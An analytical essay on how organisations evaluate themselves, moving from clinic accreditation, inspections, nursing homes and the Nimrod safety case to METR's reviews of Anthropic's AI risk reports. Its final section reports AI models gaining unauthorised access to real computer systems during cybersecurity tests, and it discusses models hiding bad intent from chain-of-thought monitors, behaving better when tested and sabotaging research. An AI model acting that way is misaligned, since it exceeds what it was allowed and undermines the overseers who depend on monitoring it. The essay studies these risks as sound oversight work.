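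The way the questionnaire was delivered may also have encouraged favourable answers. A surveyor handed it to the doctor at the end of the visit, before writing the report that the accreditation board would use for its decision. Half of the clinic's payment for taking part, which came to 20,000 Danish kroner per doctor, depended on that decision. Mølgaard and colleagues regard delivery by the surveyor as a strength because doctors generally trusted the surveyors, and it probably contributed to the high response rate. The doctors also apparently felt little need to give favourable answers, since more than half saw no improvement in emergency preparedness and more than two-thirds saw none in prescription renewals.

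Clinics were much more likely to report improvement if the team shared an understanding of why they were preparing the guidelines. For emergency preparedness, the odds of reporting improvement were about five times as high in these clinics (odds ratio 5.07, 95% confidence interval 3.06 to 8.40, adjusted for clinic size and type). The unadjusted odds ratio was 4.41, which corresponds to improvement being reported by roughly 20% of clinics without a shared understanding and just over half of those with one.

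The argument about commitment predicts this. However, one doctor usually answered both questions, and in 73% of clinics that doctor filled in the form alone. The answer about shared understanding is therefore often one doctor's opinion of what the nurses and receptionists thought. Doctors who found accreditation worthwhile would be inclined to say that the team had understood its purpose and that the clinic was better for it, while those who found it a nuisance would be inclined to deny both.

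It is also somewhat unclear what respondents mean by "better". Staff at a clinic that has written its first procedure for cardiac arrest may honestly believe the clinic is better prepared, even if nobody has practised the procedure. Researchers could reduce this ambiguity by asking for checkable facts, such as the date of the last resuscitation drill and who took part.

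## Fieldwork and inquiries into how self-evaluation is done

Researchers who interview staff at length, or are present when inspectors arrive, can learn what people mean by a survey answer such as "better".

Tina Drud Due, Thorkil Thorsen and Marius Brostrøm Kousgaard did fieldwork in 11 Danish family doctors' clinics that were due for their compulsory accreditation visit in 2017. They interviewed doctors and staff separately, once during the preparations and again some months after the visit. They also watched ten of the visits and interviewed ten of the surveyors.

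### What Danish clinics changed

The list of changes in *Experiences of accreditation impact in general practice* shows which standards the clinics acted on.

| Standard | Clinics that changed something (of 11) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hygiene | 11 | Replacing an ordinary oven with a proper steriliser |
| Following up test results | 10 | Setting computer reminders for results that have not arrived |
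| Checking patients' identity | 9 | Asking more often for the social security number |
| Confidentiality | 9 | Locking the computer screen when leaving the room |
| Storing medicines and equipment | 8 | Checking expiry dates regularly |
| Emergencies | 7 | Putting together a box of emergency medicines |
| Prescriptions | 2 | Requiring an appointment before renewing some medicines |
| Referrals | 1 | Updating the medicine list when referring a patient |
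| Coordinating patients' care | 0 | None |

Most of the standards near the top concern things that a visitor can see or staff can put on a checklist. One clinic's only hygiene change was to clean thoroughly before the visit. Clinics mostly left the standards near the bottom alone because they believed they already met them. They may have been right, but nobody measured this. Some doctors complained that the standards left out how they treat patients and deal with them personally, which they considered the most important part of their work.

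Clinics made most of these changes while preparing, before any surveyor had told them to, so the self-evaluation prompted action. Staff thought many of the changes unimportant. One said that their clinic disinfected more than before, although it had never had any infections.

Other changes probably helped patients. At the clinic that began to require appointments for prescription renewals, staff said that some patients had stopped taking medicines they no longer needed, which fits the small fall in prescriptions in the Danish trial. A doctor at another clinic had since seen a few patients with chest pains and was glad to know exactly where the right medicine was. Nurses at a third clinic used the standards to get hygiene improvements that the doctors had previously refused.

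The preparations also took time away from patients. Doctors at two clinics said their waiting lists had grown, and one of those clinics gave up its weekly teaching meeting for a year to work through the standards. People at four clinics thought accreditation had been worth the effort, people at three thought it had not, and people at the other four were divided or ambivalent. Those who were satisfied tended to be at clinics whose doctors had liked the idea from the start, so these opinions may partly reflect what people already believed.

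### Writing for the surveyors

*Understanding accreditation standards in general practice* (Due, Thorsen and Kousgaard, 2019) reports that much of the time clinics spent on accreditation went on working out what the standards meant. One doctor compared the standards to Buddhist texts, which can be very short and contain a whole universe. Almost every clinic used the model procedures available online. Some treated them as a template, and a few copied them word for word where they matched what the clinic already did.

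Nobody at the clinics knew how strict the surveyors would be, so some wrote their procedures in a more complicated and official style than they would have used for themselves. One clinic was sure that it already met the standards, but a nurse there said the team had still spent "an enormous amount of energy" worrying about the wording. Documents displaced other work here because of anxiety rather than cynicism. The same clinic also ran quizzes and practice inspections and sent a nurse to visit frail elderly patients, so paperwork and real improvement can go together.

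One doctor took the opposite approach and compared accreditation to taking a car for its inspection. He waited for the surveyors to tell him what was wrong. They found, among other things, that he was sterilising instruments in an ordinary oven, which he then replaced. His clinic was the only one of the 11 that needed a second visit, but he had spent much less time preparing than the other doctors.

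In *The survey visit as a key evaluative event in accreditation*, Due, Thorsen and Kousgaard (2021) found that surveyors concentrated on areas that looked weak in a clinic's documents and asked few or no questions about areas the clinic had described well. A clinic that wrote well could therefore get a lighter inspection. Some surveyors looked beyond the documents. One opened the cupboards at a clinic and found the emergency medicines placed more or less at random, which she would not have guessed from what the clinic had written.

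IKAS, the accreditation institute, told its surveyors to believe what they heard unless they had a reason not to. It accredited 1,596 of the 1,606 clinics that went through the programme.

Five of the 11 clinics in the study had misled the surveyors in some way, mostly over requirements that they thought excessive:

- A nurse took off her rings a few days before the visit so that nobody would ask about them.
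- A doctor who normally wore long sleeves wore short ones for the day.
- Another doctor claimed that the clinic had daily cleaning. She had not meant to, but had heard that colleagues would say the same and was afraid of standing out.
- Two clinics did a special clean just before the visit.

The standard on patients' identity shows that real change and pretence can occur together. Nine clinics said they had begun to ask for social security numbers more often, but three of them also hid from the surveyors that they did not fully meet the requirement. At one of the three, a doctor admitted during the visit that they didn't always ask patients they knew well. IKAS wanted this corrected, and one of the doctors later told it that they now asked everyone, although the clinic had changed nothing.

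Due and colleagues concluded that visits based on trust are good at finding misunderstandings but poor at detecting deliberate concealment, and therefore work best when staff accept the standards. This seems right, though the researchers also depended on what the clinics told them. Doctors who were willing to tell a researcher that they had put on short sleeves for the surveyors might not admit to something worse.

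### Who does the checking

Norwegian inspectors announce ordinary healthcare inspections about eight weeks ahead. *Inspecting teams' and organisations' expectations regarding external inspections in health care* (Hovlid, Teig and colleagues, 2020) studied what happens during those weeks through group interviews with 75 managers, clinical staff and inspectors involved in six planned inspections, three in hospitals and three in local services such as nursing homes.

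In every case, managers responded to the announcement by assessing their own service. What happened next depended on how they did it.

In one organisation, managers and staff agreed that care was already good and made no changes in response to the inspection. This may have been sensible, since they had been working on the subject for two or three years. In other organisations, managers and staff examined the care together, found that it wasn't good enough and began to improve it before the inspectors came. One manager admitted that they had not been in control of their routines when the inspection was announced.

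Elsewhere, managers gathered the written guidelines, judged from them that care was adequate, and did nothing except update the guidelines. Their staff disagreed. One said staff had reported poor care to management several times, and that she felt managers overrated the service. These staff hoped the inspectors would expose the problem, and said a glowing report would mean the inspectors had done a poor job.

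An outsider who knows only that an organisation reviewed itself and found no need for change cannot tell the first of these responses from the last. The obvious way to find out is to ask the people who do the work. Inspectors can do this easily, and a self-evaluation form could require the staff's rating alongside the managers'.

Hovlid and colleagues also found that organisations did more before the visit when inspectors had talked about improvement than when they had emphasised control. The researchers think the inspectors' language made the difference. It may have, but Norwegian inspectors know the providers in their area well and might take a friendlier tone with those they expect to respond. The inspections also covered different subjects, from nutrition to suicide risk, and six cases are too few to separate these explanations. The researchers had no measurements of care, so they could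 not check whether the improvements reached patients.

### Training and support in schools

Schools often lack the skills to evaluate themselves, even when they are willing. For *School self-evaluation an international or country specific imperative for school improvement?*, Brown, Gardezi and colleagues (2021) interviewed principals and teachers at 23 schools in Bulgaria, Greece, Ireland and the Spanish region of Extremadura. Almost everyone liked the idea of self-evaluation, including people who had never done it.

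Irish schools had the most experience of self-evaluation, which had been compulsory in Ireland since 2012. All the Irish schools in the study used the inspectorate's guidelines. Their principals had all received some training but still found it hard to turn data into targets. One said there was so much data that it was sometimes difficult to see what was useful.

Bulgaria tried to make self-evaluation compulsory without clear indicators or the necessary training. Schools resisted, and the government suspended the rule. Some teachers who had just started to develop their own tools stopped. In Greece, where governments had repeatedly changed the system, teachers said that they had received no training in self-evaluation. One summed up an earlier attempt as "Much work for nothing".

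Extremadura had a training programme in which a few teachers were supposed to pass on what they learned to their colleagues. One participant thought it hadn't been worthwhile, because the course served many different schools and was hard to apply in any of them. A principal said another obstacle was that about half the teachers left within a year, which means the school has to start again every September.

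Brown and colleagues concluded that self-evaluation needs training, time and a policy that stays stable for years. The Irish experience supports this, but Ireland differs from Bulgaria and Greece in many other ways, including how much teachers trust the government. The study also has no evidence on whether teaching improved anywhere. It is more convincing about what happens when schools lack support. Teachers who have never learned to interpret test results can't find out much by evaluating their school, even if they try honestly, so they do little more than fill in the form.

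### Improvement logs in Australian nursing homes

Braithwaite and colleagues did the longest fieldwork on these questions, studying nursing homes in Australia, England and the United States from the 1980s to the 2000s. They watched all or much of 157 inspections, surveyed 410 Australian homes and took the inspectors' training courses.

In the late 1980s, Australian inspectors judged homes against 31 broad standards, mostly about residents' lives, such as their privacy and freedom from pain. Homes' ratings of themselves had a correlation of 0.88 with the inspectors' ratings. That is much stronger than for most of the self-ratings described earlier but, as with the school test results in Madhya Pradesh, it does not rule out inflated ratings.

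From the late 1990s, a new accreditation scheme also required homes to prove that they were continuously improving. Each home kept a log that set out the self-evaluation cycle on a single sheet, with columns for the problem, the planned action, the person responsible, the completion date and how the home would measure the result.

The researchers saw several ways of filling the log without improving much. Homes listed routine repairs, such as fixing a loose handrail, instead of asking why handrails kept coming loose. One director of nursing wrote her improvements in the front of a black book and kept another list in the back to save for the next visit. The researchers also heard of homes "letting something slip so you can improve it later". They couldn't say how common this was.

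Inspectors sometimes helped homes find improvements to record. One who was running out of time asked for three improvements, apparently not caring which, so that she could record the home as meeting the standard. Another asked a director of nursing whether she could list the new gardener as an improvement.

The accreditation agency reported that 98.7% of homes met all 44 of its standards. It reached that figure by including homes that had failed an inspection and fixed the problems later. At one inspection the researchers watched, all three assessors privately agreed that the poor care worried them, but they reported no failures. When a regulator measures success by a rising compliance score, its inspectors also have a reason to prefer good documents.

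But Braithwaite and colleagues thought the scheme was starting to work. They considered the shift towards continuous improvement the biggest change in Australian homes since the 1980s.

In 2004, residents of a care home in Sydney were falling unusually often. Care staff would pick people up and look after them without recording the fall, and some staff from formerly Communist countries were afraid of being blamed. The home's quality committee studied the few records it had and noticed a problem with residents' footwear. It sent families information about safe shoes and suggested giving them as Father's Day presents. Because nobody got into trouble, staff became more willing to record falls, and the home could then look for other causes.

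In this case the self-evaluation started from something happening to residents, and staff could report it without risk. The home could also choose which problem to work on. Homes that had to show improvement on many standards at once tended to collect trivial improvements, and the researchers suggested that doing a few difficult things well might be better.

A good measure must also be able to show poor results. Some homes began to use measures that could do this, such as a standard scale for observing residents' pain, or hired consultants to compare their infections with those of similar homes. But the researchers never saw an accreditation report that used a home's own survey to show that things were getting worse for residents, which suggests that homes and inspectors were choosing the favourable figures.

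Inspectors could still make a difference if they looked beyond the log. In 2005 the researchers watched one notice an old dressing on a resident who said that no nurse had checked the wound. The acting director of nursing, who was supposed to monitor every wound in the home, didn't know about this one. The inspector then examined the records of the only other resident with a wound and of one who had recently died, and found similar gaps. Managers insisted that the care was good and only the documentation had lapsed. That defence would have been reasonable if the inspector had first found the problem in the files, but she had found it by looking at a resident's dressing.

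How inspectors treat staff also seems to matter. Two years later, compliance had improved in homes whose inspectors had firmly disapproved of failures while treating staff with respect, and had fallen in homes whose inspectors had treated staff as bad people. Inspectors were not randomly assigned to homes, so this is only a correlation, and it concerns compliance scores. It is consistent with the Sydney case, in which staff concealed falls because they feared blame.

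Two of the researchers sat on a nursing home's accreditation committee and advised the Australian government, and they admit that their questions sometimes changed inspectors' decisions. They also point out that one of the clearest improvements in Australian homes, the move to single rooms, came from government money and ten-year building targets.

### Mid Staffordshire

Official inquiries can compel witnesses and read internal documents, so they often give the most detailed account of how a self-evaluation came about. The inquiry into the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust, led by the barrister Robert Francis, is one of the best known.

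The board of the trust that ran Stafford Hospital wrote the annual declarations that passed the Healthcare Commission's check in 2007. Meanwhile, patients at the hospital lay in soiled bedclothes, sometimes with water out of reach, and untrained staff assessed people arriving at the emergency department.

Francis called the declarations inaccurate and saw them as part of a culture of self-promotion. The trust took comfort from good news and explained away bad news. When statistics published in 2007 suggested that too many of its patients were dying, managers blamed errors in the hospital's data coding. They were not necessarily lying, because a board that wants to believe its hospital is good can sincerely sign a false statement.

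The same Commission later exposed the hospital. Alarmed by the death rates, it began an investigation in 2008. Its staff read files and also talked to patients, relatives and nurses. In 2009 it reported that emergency care had been appalling.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a type of patrol aircraft that had been flying for more than 30 years, caught fire over Afghanistan. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked and ignited on a duct carrying very hot air.

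The Nimrod aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before the disaster. According to the extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote it with a Ministry of Defence project team, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who reviewed the disaster, reported in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers.

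According to his summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", so it had not finished assessing them. The hot duct was among these hazards. But at meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had completed the task.

The people who should have noticed did not read the work carefully. The ministry's team put a fairly junior person in charge, without enough supervision, and did not involve the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ approved the work without reading the reports properly. Each of the three organisations involved could assume that another had thought the work through.

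This stemmed from a belief that the answer was already known. In a passage quoted by Bruxelles2 (2009), Haddon-Cave wrote that most people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so writing the safety case became "essentially a paperwork and 'tickbox' exercise". The Norwegian managers who read their guidelines and found nothing to improve made a similar mistake, though with much less at stake.

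Critics can challenge the reasoning in a safety case only if they read it. The Nimrod case also shows that a gap as large as 40% of the hazards can go unnoticed in a long document. Haddon-Cave proposed replacing such documents with shorter "risk cases". According to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, the qualities required of these included being succinct, easy to understand and "home-grown". Being home-grown is probably the most important, because an operator that writes its own case has to think about its own aircraft.

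### Failures, successes and how common they are

Public inquiries examine failures, so they offer no comparison with hospitals that evaluated themselves well. If nine out of ten safety cases were careless and this made no difference to accidents, about nine out of ten accident inquiries would still find a careless safety case. Haddon-Cave and Francis also knew the outcome, which makes an unfinished hazard assessment look much more alarming than it would have before the fire.

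This objection applies only partly to the Nimrod inquiry, because the inquiry linked a specific gap in the safety case to a specific fire. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and that the crew would have lived. This is good evidence that a paper exercise can lead to deaths when it replaces a real assessment, but not that most safety cases are like this one.

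The successes are just as selective, because people enjoy telling researchers about problems they prevented, such as falls. Comparing them with the failures is still useful because the differences are fairly consistent. At the Sydney home, in the Danish clinic that changed how it renewed prescriptions, and in the Norwegian services that improved before their inspection, people who did the work examined what was happening to patients or residents and had the authority to change it. In the failures, the people who wrote the document were usually some distance from the work. The Stafford board was far from the wards, BAE Systems did not fly the aircraft, and the coordinators who carried forms between schools and officials in Madhya Pradesh were in much the same position.

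Fieldwork can't show how often each of these things happens. Five of the 11 Danish clinics (45%) misled their surveyors, but the researchers chose the clinics for variety. Even if they had chosen at random, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 17% to 77%. A few of the deceptions were also trivial, such as one involving short sleeves. England's random inspections of NHS declarations gave a usable estimate of how many declarations were wrong but revealed little about how a board came to sign one.

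## What outside reviewers found in AI developers' own risk assessments

Outsiders have published reviews of some AI developers' risk reports, showing in detail what a company got wrong about itself. They read these reports much earlier than Charles Haddon-Cave read the Nimrod's safety case, which was after 14 people had died. Most of the detail comes from reviews of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. In all five rounds of review between October 2025 and November 2026, METR agreed that the risk was low, but it became less and less satisfied with the evidence.

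### Laws, a code and an accord

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes self-evaluation compulsory for the largest AI developers. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Before releasing a major new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and report serious safety incidents. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, including a materially misleading statement about these risks. But the law doesn't require anyone outside the company to check the assessment.

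The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess their models' risks. Developers can show that they comply by signing the EU's voluntary code of practice, which dates from July 2025, but the Act applies to them whether or not they sign. Those that sign send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. They also agree to have independent evaluators examine the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator.

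The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

| Arrangement | Legal force | Outside check |
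|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law | None required; the state receives summaries |
| EU AI Act | Law | The AI Office can demand information and impose fines |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Reports to the AI Office; independent evaluators, with exceptions |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Auditors due by 31 December 2026 |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The company's own policy | External review is an aim |

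Anthropic issues its risk reports under the policy in the last row. Under the version it adopted in February 2026, the company publishes a report every three to six months and will "work towards" comprehensive public review by outsiders. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company can change the policy whenever it likes, so he reads it as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. METR could review the reports in such detail only because Anthropic chose to let it.

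### The first review

Anthropic published its first report of this kind in October 2025 as practice for future obligations under its policy. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) considered whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were misaligned, meaning that they pursued aims their developers hadn't intended, and might act on those aims in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. It concluded that this risk was "very low, but not fully negligible".

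The report was structured as a safety case. It considered nine ways a model might do serious damage, such as poisoning the training data of future models. It relied on three general claims: Opus 4 made too many mistakes on long, complex tasks to carry out an elaborate plan, it could not reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

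In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers agreed with the conclusion and thought the evidence as a whole supported it, but they had three significant objections. A model might act on simple bad intentions without writing them down. It might recognise that it was being tested and behave better than usual. Anthropic also hadn't explained how difficult it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or poison training data, given the precautions the company actually took.

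The most productive part of the review was a list of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm. One concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. People and automated monitors can check this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. But if training has penalised the model for writing suspicious things, innocent-looking reasoning may only mean that it has learned not to write them. Anthropic at first indicated that training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

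Anthropic's self-evaluation contained an error that the company could have found on its own but didn't find until somebody asked. METR couldn't check most of the other answers as thoroughly. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's replies, but had completed only one such interview when it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 23 issues, six of them significant. The published version lists 12, three of them significant, even though some of the 12 are new. Anthropic's report therefore improved, but not necessarily its models or its handling of them. Anthropic (2025) explained in the main report that its edits in response to reviewers mainly clarified the existing situation rather than introducing new safeguards.

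METR did find it promising that Anthropic had suggested steps to reduce training pressure on the reasoning of future models. The company's August 2026 report covered the subject again, in a section that Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes as being about exposing the models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot".

### Two reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, again put the risk at very low but not negligible. In its March review, METR agreed but thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's own tests for misalignment hadn't caught, and suspected there was more.

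METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic had revised the report by 3 March, and METR reviewed both versions. It advised people to read its review of the original. Reviewing the original is useful because it leaves a record of how well the company had assessed itself before outsiders helped.

The review published in May was much more critical. It covered the section on automating research and development in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026). If AI did most AI research, models might become dangerous faster than anyone could prepare. Anthropic concluded that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

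Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so they could no longer show its limits. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the survey in enough detail to show how it went wrong.

The crucial question was whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have chosen "unlikely", and the result would have looked unanimously reassuring.

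Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed that the model met the threshold, after contacting five who had at first answered differently. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. The company told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". According to METR, Anthropic should have said that after the follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer.

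METR called the miscount a significant issue, but rated as "minor" the possibility that the follow-up had pushed staff towards reassuring answers. The choice of whom to contact seems more serious than the miscount, which involved one answer out of 16 and hardly changes the result. Anthropic went back only to the five staff whose answers implied higher risk. If a quarter of the 16 had misread the question, the follow-up could have corrected the mistakes among those five, but about three of the other 11 would also have misread it, and their mistakes would have stayed in the data. This would make the result more reassuring even if nobody intended it.

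The wording may have had a similar effect. Staff read at the top of the survey that it was one of the company's main inputs for ruling a higher risk level in or out, and the questions in the key table were about abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their own work. In its 2025 trial with experienced programmers, participants thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer.

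METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate AI research. METR replied that progress could still speed up enormously if AI wrote all the code and ran and analysed all the experiments while people only chose the direction. By August, Anthropic had updated its threshold for this risk, though not necessarily because of METR's objection.

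METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. This is a better argument than "safe anyway" was for the Nimrod, because a model that could do a whole profession's research would be hard to overlook after months of public use. But the self-evaluation added little to this outside evidence.

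METR published two versions of this review as well. The second assumed that Anthropic would correct its account of the survey, so it left out the objection to the miscount but kept the criticisms of the survey's design. METR began its official review on 6 March and sent Anthropic both versions more than seven weeks later, on 27 April. By then the company had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the risk report nor the review covered.

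### A higher rating in August

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered the company's models up to 15 July, including Model 2, which it had no plans to release. Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from very low to low. A personal blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at low "but with noticeably less conviction", again because its tests had become too easy.

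According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the report also disclosed that a safeguard meant to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not covered contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. The company did not notice for eleven months, and it worsened its rating for that category of weapons after finding out. A report written only to reassure people would hardly have included such an embarrassing failure, so the disclosure is evidence that Anthropic's self-evaluation is more than ritualism. It is equally good evidence that the company had been wrong about its own safeguards.

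METR's review of the misalignment section followed on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on the company's safeguards or training.

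That a model isn't yet good enough at causing harm is an uncomfortable basis for agreeing that it is safe, because that basis gets weaker with every more capable model. The company has to make a new argument for its next model, whereas it could have reused some of the old one if it had shown that its safeguards worked.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The internal version included examples that the company had left out of the public one, and these made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

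### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The last of the five rounds drew on far more information than the earlier ones. Between mid-August and late October 2026, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently it trained them, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with important staff. METR did not try the unreleased models itself. On 5 November it published two documents, a new investigation and a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August report.

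In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. According to passages quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR attributed most of the acceleration, with significant uncertainty, to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

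In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company was less definite in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it considered a true figure above two plausible.

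The public statement therefore accurately reported Anthropic's best guess, but it left out the uncertainty, which mattered a great deal because the estimate was so close to the threshold. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR also judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

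Part of the apparent disagreement may come from what each side was measuring. METR's factor of two describes how much faster the models were improving for any reason, while Anthropic's August statement was about how much AI had sped up research. If the total is 2.0 and AI accounts for 60% of the extra speed, AI's own contribution is 1 + 0.6 = 1.6. If it accounts for nearly all of it, the two figures are almost the same. (The 60% is an invented number, and the sum assumes that the causes simply add up.)

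On 10 November, in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The public record doesn't establish that METR's review forced this admission. Anthropic said that it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Its policy applies in either case. On the day that METR published, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, had said that the company would soon report where it stood. By then, Anthropic's staff had been working through the same data with METR for 11 weeks, so even they might find it hard to tell which side had persuaded the other.

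| METR's review | Anthropic's conclusion | Did METR agree? | METR's view of the evidence | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk very low, not fully negligible | Yes | Enough overall, with three significant issues | Anthropic had revised sections during the review |
| March 2026 | Sabotage risk very low, not negligible | Yes | Several supporting claims weak | Revised version, which METR also reviewed |
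| May 2026 | Risk from automated research very low | Yes, because of outside evidence | Inadequate | METR expected a correction to the survey result |
| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment risk low | Yes, as a best guess | Far from adequate for ruling out misalignment | METR made minor changes to its own wording |
| 5 November 2026 | Risk from automated research low | Yes, but the threshold may already have been crossed | Public report understated the acceleration | Anthropic said on 10 November that it had met the threshold |

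The fourth column gets worse from top to bottom. Anthropic may have become worse at assessing itself, but the models became more capable, so the same quality of evidence ruled out less. The reviews also covered different subjects, and METR had better access by the end. Five reviews by one organisation aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

### An incident that turned up in the files

Although no reviewer had planned it, METR's requests for records led Anthropic to disclose, on 30 July 2026, three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought the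 models might have been online.

Anthropic explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its search had missed some transcripts. It discovered them in August while compiling records for METR, and found a fourth incident in them. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, from which an automated first stage selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

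Assembling the transcripts for METR led Anthropic to the discovery before METR had examined them. Danish family doctors likewise made most of their changes before the surveyors arrived. The first three incidents show that Anthropic was willing to look without METR, but the request made the company notice that it had been looking in too few places.

The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the model that METR reviewed in March and May. Both times, METR's confidence rested partly on the absence of bad news since the model's release. METR was right about public use, because the incident took place in a test, and nothing catastrophic followed. But an absence of known incidents is weaker evidence when one has gone unread in the company's files for months. In October 2025, METR had recommended that Anthropic put more effort into collecting and documenting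 incidents, so that claims to have found none would be more convincing.

Outsiders can also learn things by testing a model that they would not learn by reading about it. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond what it was allowed to do in nine of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test, affecting real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic uses for its publicly released models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared in October alongside an independent report, so readers had another explanation of the model's behaviour besides the company's own.

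### Who controlled what METR could publish

METR depends on the companies it reviews for information, and each review came with conditions. In October 2025 it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic checked the text before publication but changed nothing. METR understood informally that the check was meant to protect confidential information. METR also said that the redactions Anthropic made to its own report were reasonable. For the March 2026 review, METR read five passages missing from the public version of the report and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

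Anthropic had stronger rights over the May review. It could redact sensitive information and veto publication, and METR wanted future agreements to exclude the veto. Anthropic could also veto or redact the review of 20 October. It used neither power in either case, although Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes after hearing its comments.

A veto can distort the record even if nobody uses it, because reviewers may soften criticism to avoid one. Vetoed reviews would also go unseen, making the published ones look more typical than they are. Anthropic reduced this second danger in May by allowing METR to say publicly, throughout the review, that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if the review had not appeared.

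In November, Anthropic could redact anything not already public from METR's report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It said the public now had to rely on METR's judgement more than it considered ideal.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other developers how to speed up their own research, increasing the risk METR was worried about. These are good reasons to keep the evidence from competitors but weaker reasons to keep it from everyone, since a government agency or a second team of reviewers could read the full report in confidence.

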